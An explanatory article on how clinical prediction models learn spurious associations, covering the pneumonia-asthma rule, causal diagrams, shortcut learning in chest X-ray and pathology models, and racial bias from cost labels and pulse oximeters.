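# Spurious Associations and Causal Pathways in Clinical Machine Learning, with Lessons from Misleading Research on Race and Gender

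## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as death or a return to hospital, from features in the health record. Researchers usually build these models from observational data, meaning records of ordinary care in which no researcher assigned treatments. Such data show which features are associated with an outcome but not, by themselves, which features cause it. A model can therefore predict an outcome very well and still be a dangerous guide to its causes. Researchers studying race and gender were mistaking associations for causes long before anyone trained such models.

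In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which generated readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

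Suppose that, among pneumonia patients at a hypothetical hospital, the death rate is 20% for those with asthma who get ordinary care, 5% for those with asthma who get intensive care, and 10% for those without asthma. The hospital sends all its asthma patients to intensive care, so its records show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. If the hospital then adopts a model trained on those records and sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, the asthma patients go home, where they get ordinary care at best. Their risk rises to at least 20%, so out of 1,000 of them, at least 200 die instead of 50. The 5% prediction was accurate only while asthma patients got intensive care, and the new rule stopped them from getting it.

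In the real project, neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its weight on asthma and change it. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks as well, but worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died, they found the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also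 appeared to lower the risk. They suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains those patterns too.

Caruana's later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more tentative about the intensive-care explanation. The project's doctors judged that the rule was probably a true pattern, because most patients with asthma had probably gone into hospital at once. The models could not be used to check this. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) lists the 46 features used for the same 14,199 patients, and admission to intensive care is not among them. Other explanations are possible. *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients*, a study of intensive care patients, also found lower mortality with asthma. It mentions early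 admission, milder disease and a quick response to treatment as reasons that researchers have proposed for similar findings in influenza. If milder disease accounted for the whole gap, sending asthma patients home might be safe. The pneumonia records cannot show whether it would be, because they include nobody who stayed at home.

### Observed risk and risk under intervention

Cooper and colleagues knew about this limit. Their data came from inpatients at 78 hospitals, so they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption can fail for conditions such as asthma. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues made the same assumption in their rule-learning study, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). The clinicians involved wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% in the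 low-risk group. One set of rules met that target, placing 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had received hospital care, so nobody can tell from the 15 deaths how many would have died at home.

Statisticians distinguish between two probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among people who happen to have the value x of feature X. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x. In the invented hospital, P(death | asthma) is 0.05, while P(death | asthma, do(care = ordinary)) is 0.20. A model trained in the usual way estimates the first number, but deciding where to treat a patient requires the second.

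*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026), a primer that takes its cases from dentistry, gives a more everyday example. Yellow fingertips may predict gum disease, because smokers get both. Quitting smoking might save a patient's teeth, but cleaning the fingertips will not. The link between fingertips and gums is a spurious association, meaning a statistical link between a feature and an outcome that does not come from the feature's effect on the outcome. Bashir and colleagues define a cause pragmatically, as something that changes the outcome when it changes. Causes are difficult to establish because each patient has one outcome with the exposure and another without it, and nobody can observe both.

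A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random, which makes the groups alike on average, so the observed difference between them estimates the treatment's effect. Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial of home against hospital care but rejected it as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home. They suggested instead giving a random subset of clinicians access to the model's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Where no trial exists, researchers have to reason from observational data, which requires them to state what they believe causes what.

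### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is the usual way to state a causal claim. Each variable is a point, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The arrows cannot form a loop. A causal pathway is a chain of arrows that all point in the same direction. Other routes between two variables can also produce a statistical association, and most errors in interpreting health data come from mistaking such a route for a causal pathway.

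Doctors may give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Severity of illness then raises the chance of both receiving the drug and dying, so the diagram is drug ← severity → death, with another arrow from drug to death if the drug has any effect. Severity is a confounder, a common cause that makes a feature and an outcome move together. In an invented hospital of 1,000 patients, the drug helps everyone who takes it.

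| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

Overall, patients on the drug die more often, 25% against 16%, although the drug lowers the death rate in both rows above. To recover the effect, one takes the death rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all patients:

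P(death | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(death | drug, severity = s) × P(severity = s)

Half the patients are severely ill, so if everyone took the drug, the rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 25%. This calculation works only because the hospital recorded severity and severity is the only confounder in the example. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, a paper on computer models of individual patients, describes how, when either condition fails, the model learns the prognosis of patients who received a treatment in the past, and its users mistake that prognosis for the treatment's effect.

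A mediator is a step on the causal pathway between a cause and its outcome. Smoking increases inflammation, which damages the gums, so inflammation mediates part of the harm. A researcher who adjusts for inflammation removes that part from the estimate and understates the total harm of smoking. Intensive care was a mediator in the pneumonia case. In the invented numbers, asthma doubles the risk of death under ordinary care, from 10% to 20%, but it also triggers intensive care, which more than offsets the added risk. If the hospital keeps its usual practices and asthma patients otherwise resemble the rest, the total effect of asthma is to lower the risk from 10% to 5%. Under those conditions, the asthma rule reflects a real effect rather than a spurious association. That effect runs through doctors' decisions, so it disappears as soon as a model changes them.

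A collider is a common effect of two things, and selecting patients on it or adjusting for it can create a false link between its causes. Bashir and colleagues give the example of gum disease, which can follow from poor plaque control or a faulty immune response. Suppose the two are unrelated in the population, 10% of people have the immune fault, and either is enough to cause the disease. Then 10% of diseased patients with heavy plaque have the fault, compared with all of those with clean teeth. A researcher who studies only gum clinic patients will therefore find that clean teeth are associated with the immune fault. Hospital data carry the same risk, since every patient in them was ill enough to be there. In a study of intensive care patients, for instance, those without asthma may be there because their illness was worse, which could make asthma look protective even if it protected nobody.

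A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The shelves stand in for income and education, which lead to regular dental visits and better habits. Proxies can do harm on a large scale. *Context is all you need* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score, applied to millions of people, that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients at a given level of illness, so the score understated their need even though it did not use race.

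A researcher can use a causal diagram to decide which variables to adjust for. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (Dyer, 2025) explains the standard rule, which is to block every path that enters the exposure through an arrow pointing at it and not to adjust for anything the exposure causes. Dyer's example is a study of older adults by Röhrig and colleagues, who found that people with certain electrocardiogram findings were more often disabled. The association remained after they adjusted for age and sex. They then drew a diagram and adjusted for the ten variables identified from it, including income, physical activity, diabetes and stroke, and the association disappeared. When an automatic procedure chose the variables by statistical fit, some confounding remained and the results still suggested a link.

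That result depends on the diagram being right. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that different causal structures can produce identical associations, so no amount of data of this kind can show by itself which diagram is right. Researchers have to draw the diagram from knowledge of the disease and of how hospitals work. They may disagree about it, but the diagram lets them see where they disagree.

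### When a good predictor does harm

A model can be useful for prediction without identifying causes. Yellow fingertips will predict gum disease as long as smoking stains fingers. In slides for a 2022 lecture, Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. The same model needs repair before it guides treatment. A group of psychiatrists argued that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, replied that this was overstated, since such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not to show what would change it. That seems right about the models' purpose, but problems arise from how people use the estimates.

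A model that predicts well at one hospital can fail at another. In the invented example, if a second hospital gives its asthma patients ordinary care, the first hospital's model will predict that 5% of them will die, when 20% will. Testing the model on patients from the first hospital will not reveal the problem, because their records contain the same pattern, and the model scores better for having learned it. Image models can fail in the same way when they rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the recorded diagnosis in the training data but is not the clinical sign the model was meant to learn.

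People may also try to change the outcome by changing the feature itself. If Röhrig and colleagues' diagram is right, correcting the electrocardiogram findings would not prevent disability, even if those findings predict it well.

Acting on a prediction can also cause harm that is harder to notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients predicted to live longer, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who gain least and withholds treatment from those who would gain most. The untreated patients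 die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy. Their early deaths match the model's predictions, so its AUC stays the same or improves.

The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and only patients with a good forecast receive it, the AUC after the model goes into use will be at least as high as before. In some simulated cases where patients were harmed, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The paper also shows that a model whose predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because nothing changes for the patients.

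A useful model can also appear inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to exaggerate the risk. A hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might switch off a model that was saving lives. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a model may not need causal methods if it is used only to estimate risk. For models that guide treatment, they recommend either randomised trials in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others do not, or models that predict a patient's outcome under each available treatment. Ideally, models that compare treatments in this way are trained on trial data. If they are trained on observational data,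 they depend on the assumption that no important confounder is missing, which often cannot be checked.

Past inequality in care makes this worse. If a group of patients has received poorer treatment than others, an accurate model will predict poorer outcomes for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that if doctors then withhold a scarce treatment because of that prediction, the poorer treatment becomes policy, and the deaths that follow appear to confirm the prediction. Retraining the model may not help. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital's cut-off for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is 10%, so these patients do not get it and they die. The next version of the model, trained on those deaths, predicts that such patients have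 no chance of survival.

A model cannot use predictive value to separate spurious associations from legitimate ones. Gorenshtein and colleagues compare two associations with race in American medicine. Black patients more often have sickle cell disease, because the gene for it is more common in some of the populations they descend from. They also receive less pain relief, because some clinicians hold false beliefs about them. Both associations help a model predict what is in the records. Gorenshtein and colleagues propose asking whether an association would persist if discriminatory care ended and the legitimate pathway stayed in place. The sickle cell link would persist, but the gap in pain relief would not. To apply this test, one must know what the entry in the race field stands for.

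### Race, ethnicity, ancestry, sex and gender in health records

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines race as a social category based on perceived physical differences, and ethnicity as one based on shared culture, language, geography, religion and history. Neither contains biological information, unlike genetic ancestry, which concerns the genes people share through common ancestors. Racial categories match genetic ancestry only loosely. When assessing a patient for sickle cell disease, a doctor can learn far more from a blood test or family history than from the patient's recorded race. In a model, race is often a proxy for the effects of racism on health, and scholars disagree about whether race itself can be a cause.

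Sex refers to bodily traits, and gender to social role and identity. Most health records mix the two. A variable labelled "sex" therefore also includes the effects of how people live and how clinicians treat them, so a difference between men and women in the data may not be biological. A single field marked male or female also may not show which organs a transgender patient has, and therefore which cancer screening the patient needs.

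American institutions mostly collect race, while many European countries record ethnicity or nationality, so when a model built on one side of the Atlantic is used on the other, its race field may be empty or contain something else. Within the United States, federal standards from 1997 set out five race categories and two for ethnicity, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino". The government revised the standards in March 2024, describing the categories as sociopolitical and not as an attempt at a biological or genetic definition. Hospitals differ even under a common standard. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that some sites in a project pooling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients had over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some sites offered a single "multiracial" option, and others let patients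 tick every category that applied.

The best practice is to ask the patient. In reality clerks have often filled in the field themselves, going by surname or appearance. Staff find the question awkward, and in one survey 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk or administrator. Tsalidis and colleagues collect several measurements of the result:

- At two New York City clinics, 33% and 22% of the patients surveyed described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's own database.
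- In a New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on record. Among patients who entered their own, 66.5% chose a different category from the one in their record.
- In two large American databases, about a quarter of patient records had only an entry such as "Unknown" or "Declined to Answer".
- Among patients admitted to two different hospitals, the records usually agreed for White and Black patients and very often disagreed for everyone else.

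These figures come from particular places, and the patients who enter their own details may not be typical, so the figures do not give a national error rate. They do show errors concentrated in the same groups. A systematic review of 56 datasets also found the worst inaccuracies among patients who were not White. Tsalidis and colleagues mention the same difficulty in matching patients to gender identity categories but give no error rate.

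Errors of this sort distort comparisons even when nobody is biased. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 20% in one group and 10% in another, and 30% of the people recorded in the first group belong to the second. The first group's recorded risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, so the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. Missing entries can make the difference look larger or smaller, depending on which patients' entries are missing. If a researcher drops those patients, the remaining sample depends on whatever led clerks to ask the question and patients to answer it.

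## Why do health records and medical images produce misleading associations?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and send bills, so an entry appears only when somebody has decided to do something. The entry therefore reflects staff habits, equipment and payment rules as well as the patient's illness, and all of these can help a model predict an outcome. In the pneumonia data, doctors already knew that asthma patients were sent to intensive care, and they recognized the effect of this practice in a readable rule. Usually the sign is harder to see, such as a time stamp or a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray.

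### The timing of a test

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year to compare how well a laboratory test's result and the timing of a doctor's order for it predict survival three years later. For each type of test, one model used the result and another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same type. Both models also used age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, at least one of these models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174 (68%).

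The white blood cell count, which rises with infection and falls with some cancer treatments, gives the clearest illustration.

| White cell count | When the doctor ordered it | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
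| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Having blood drawn at 4 am is associated with death because doctors mostly see sick patients at that hour. The causal diagram is hour of test ← illness → death, so the hour is a proxy for how ill the patient was, and moving the test to the afternoon would not prevent deaths. Whether a test was ordered at all was also associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of test studied. Survival was usually worse among patients who had the test ordered, but it was better for 22 types, including cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

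Agniel and colleagues regard the timing of tests as a useful signal if the analyst models it explicitly, which is reasonable for forecasts within the same two hospitals. But the signal depends on local routine. If another hospital drew blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a model that had learned the Boston pattern would overstate the risk of that hospital's healthier patients. The study deliberately used simple models, each with one type of test, so the 68% figure measures the relative value of timing and results in raw records. A model that used a full medical history might gain less from timing.

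Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the anaesthetists' grading of their physical health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. Researchers often keep only patients whose records are complete enough to analyse, which favours sicker patients. Selecting on a collider, in this case record completeness, can create a false link between any two diseases that each lead to many tests.

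Newer models have the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors test more often as disease gets worse and often order a test because they already suspect something. The study used a separately trained network to fill in whichever of 39 blood measurements were missing, but the prediction model could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered.

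### Hospitals and their machines

X-rays contain information about much more than the body, though they seem to record it more directly than a list of test orders does. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana, and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

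A gap that wide makes the name of the hospital a powerful predictor. Take two equally large hospitals with pneumonia rates of 34% and 1%, and 1,000 patients from each. The first has 340 patients with pneumonia and 660 without, and the second has 10 with and 990 without. Now suppose a model looks at no lungs at all and gives every patient in the first hospital the same high score and every patient in the second the same low one. The AUC compares each of the 350 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,650 who do not, which makes 577,500 pairs:

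- In 340 × 990 = 336,600 pairs, the patient with pneumonia is in the first hospital and the other patient in the second, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 340 × 660 + 10 × 990 = 234,300 pairs, both patients are in the same hospital. Their scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In the remaining 10 × 660 = 6,600 pairs, the model ranks them the wrong way round.

AUC = (336,600 + ½ × 234,300) / 577,500 ≈ 0.79

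The same model has an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital. Ranking the real test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, which is higher than in the invented case because the NIH supplied most of the images without pneumonia.

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but this score depended heavily on how they grouped the test images.

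| Test images | AUC of the jointly trained network |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network did worse on each hospital alone than on the two combined, most likely because part of its combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. A network trained to identify the source of an image was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the style of the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The token wasn't necessary, though, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

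To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and set the rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Overall prevalence was the same in both sets, so the difference in rates between the hospitals probably caused the change.

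The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The jointly trained network did no worse in Indiana than the networks each trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. In the natural data, pooling the hospitals therefore seems to have inflated the internal test score more than it damaged the network. A hospital that bought the network because of its 0.931 score would still have found that it performed worse than expected.

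Misleading associations can arise even when a model is trained and tested in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images by hand.

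A follow-up paper, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020), dealt with one cue, the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians usually take an X-ray from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand, so the view is a clue to severity. Janizek and Erion trained a network to detect pneumonia while penalising it for encoding the view. It did better at an outside hospital than a standard network, which supports the idea that the standard network had been using the view as a shortcut. The method can only be used once someone has identified the cue.

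#### COVID-19 X-rays

The two-hospital problem is worst when one source supplies all the sick patients and the other all the healthy ones, because a model can then reach an AUC of 1 by recognising the source. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers short of images built datasets this way. Janizek, who was by then working on these datasets, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about disease.

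To study the practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on this mixture did very well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research group had published both. These networks also did well on images from the source they were trained on and poorly on images from elsewhere.

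Several experiments suggested that the networks relied on these cues. Maps of the influential image regions often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the picture. When the team swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Simpler networks failed in the same way. So did networks tested only against Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infections that don't show on the images are unlikely to explain the drop.

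DeGrave and colleagues also found that a shortcut can still work at another hospital. Their networks recognised a patient's sex in images from both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to maintain its score at the second hospital without detecting the infection. Positioning also differed between positive and negative patients in both collections. A fall in performance at a new site is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but steady performance is weaker evidence that there is none.

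Even that test remains uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies in which researchers adapted large, general-purpose imaging models to medical tasks, and could confirm external validation on independent data in 173 (24.5%).

#### Pathology slides

Large models trained on varied images can have these problems too. In pathology, developers train foundation models on huge collections of microscope images with no diagnoses attached, and other teams build diagnostic tools on top of them. The training method rewards a model for capturing any difference between images. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so the model captures those differences along with the features of the tumour.

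*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten pathology foundation models tested strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When a cancer classifier built on these models made a mistake, the cause was often an image of a different tissue class from the same centre. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* with PathoROB, a public test covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, compares how often images that a model places close together share a biological class with how often they share a medical centre. All 20 models they tested had robustness deficits. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores in the study's preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended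 to score higher.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that one could identify a slide's hospital from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labeled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the slide came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. The hospital's signature led to this error only because the training data linked the hospital to a diagnosis, as in the pneumonia X-rays.

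Correcting stain colours and adjusting features for each laboratory reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. More recent work retrains the models themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the robustness index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 across all the models tested, with scores moving towards about 0.9. The models' ability to group tissue by class changed little. This is progress on a technical signature that researchers know about and can vary on purpose, but retraining of this kind does not address differences in which patients each hospital treats.

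### Treatment in the picture, and predictions that make no sense

Some shortcuts come from medical care that is the same everywhere. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show the drain. The causal order is pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain, so a network that relies on drains detects patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. It may miss untreated patients, for whom an alert would matter most.

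Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect in a network that detected pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Testing the network at a second hospital would probably not expose this gap, since doctors there use chest drains too. To find it, someone has to evaluate the network separately on treated and untreated patients.

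In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ordinary networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer, outcomes that an X-ray could not plausibly show. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. However, an X-ray can reveal the clinic and its equipment, as well as a patient's sex and recorded race, and these correlate with diet. The researchers linked the predictions to several such variables and found that they could not simply remove the cues by preprocessing the images.

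The same problem can arise with plausible targets. When a team reports that a network can detect an unsuspected condition from a scan with an AUC of 0.73, readers may take the number as evidence that the scan contains a biological sign. But a network can reach a similar AUC without such a sign, as it did when predicting beer consumption.

A shortcut can even be a real biological feature of the tissue. Fayyaz Minhas, whose group studied models that predict molecular features of tumours from slides, compares them in ICT&Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* to someone who judges a restaurant by its queue. The models often used other tumour features that usually accompany the one they were supposed to detect, so their predictions can fail in patients who have one feature without the other.

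### When the label or the instrument is wrong

The best-known case in the study of racial bias is a risk score with a misleading label, unlike the examples so far, in which the label was roughly accurate and the problem was in the features. American health systems use such scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and closer follow-up to people with complex needs. The label was the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, used as a proxy for need.

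*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Their blood pressure and diabetes were also less well controlled, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

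The score predicted cost, as its developers intended, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients because they received less care. Illness leads to care, which leads to cost, and barriers such as distance, lost wages and distrust limit the care patients receive. By predicting cost, the developers built the effects of these barriers into a measure of need. An audit that compared predicted with actual cost in each racial group would not have detected this problem.

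The researchers estimated what would happen if, at each level of the score, the programme replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new scores on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

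The researchers and the company that made the score repeated the analysis in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A count of diagnosed conditions is much closer to the programme's purpose than cost is, but it is still an imperfect label. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses, so a score trained on this count may understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

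An instrument can introduce the same kind of error before any model exists. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within minutes. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% at one Michigan hospital, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

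A model that takes the oximeter reading as an input can get the same number for two patients whose blood oxygen levels differ. If the model does not use race, it will tend to underestimate the danger for patients with dark skin. If it does use race, it may learn a correction for the device's error that looks like a biological difference between Black and White patients. The correction would be poor because recorded race is a loose proxy for skin colour, which Sjoding and colleagues did not measure. It would also become wrong once the hospital bought better oximeters. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test their oximeters on more people, across the full range of skin tones.

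### Data changed by the model itself

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions also affect the hospital's records. Suppose that patients of a certain type have a 30% risk of dying from sepsis under ordinary care and that early treatment halves this risk. A model flags anyone above 20%, staff treat these patients early, and 150 out of 1,000 die instead of 300. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict a 15% risk for the same type of patient. That is below the threshold, so the model stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them early, and deaths return to 300. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients the model flagged and what staff then did, and the developers have to use that information when they retrain the model.

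Withholding treatment has the opposite effect on the model's apparent accuracy. In a hypothetical version of the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours, 100 have slow-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy at first. Within six months, 50 patients in the first group and 30 in the second die. A model that ranks patients by tumour growth alone has an AUC of about 0.60. If the centre then uses this model to deny radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 80 of them die instead of 50. The AUC rises to about 0.75, so the model appears to have improved even though 30 more people have died.

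A model can also change the recorded label without changing anyone's health. For example, 10% of patients in each of two groups might have an undetected disease. If a model wrongly rates the first group as high-risk, doctors might test 90% of its members and only 30% of the second group. With a perfect test, the records will show the disease in 9% of the first group and 3% of the second. The error has created data that seem to support it, and retraining the model on those data will strengthen the error. Agniel and colleagues found the same pattern in Boston, except that here software helps decide who gets tested.

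### Three sources of bias that can look alike

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort the ways in which a dataset can mislead a model about groups of patients. A group may be a race, a sex or the patients of one hospital. They start from a dataset without bias, which they define by a condition on the image and the label. Let Y be the label, X_Z the signs of disease in the image and X_A whatever in the image reveals the patient's group. In an unbiased dataset

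P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

so a model that has seen the signs of disease gains nothing by working out the group. The condition fails if the group is connected to how common the disease is, to how the disease looks or to how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation. Each can come from a direct cause or from the way patients were selected, and each can be something a model ought to use.

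| Disparity | A difference the model should use | A difference that misleads it | What can be done about the misleading kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes which patients of each race appear in the data | Collect more data, rebalance the groups or stop the model from using group information |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | One region refers patients for ultrasound later, when disease is more advanced | Collect better data; no general technical remedy is known |
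| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis from a scan | Labelling software reads English reports better than Spanish ones | Relabel the images by one consistent standard |

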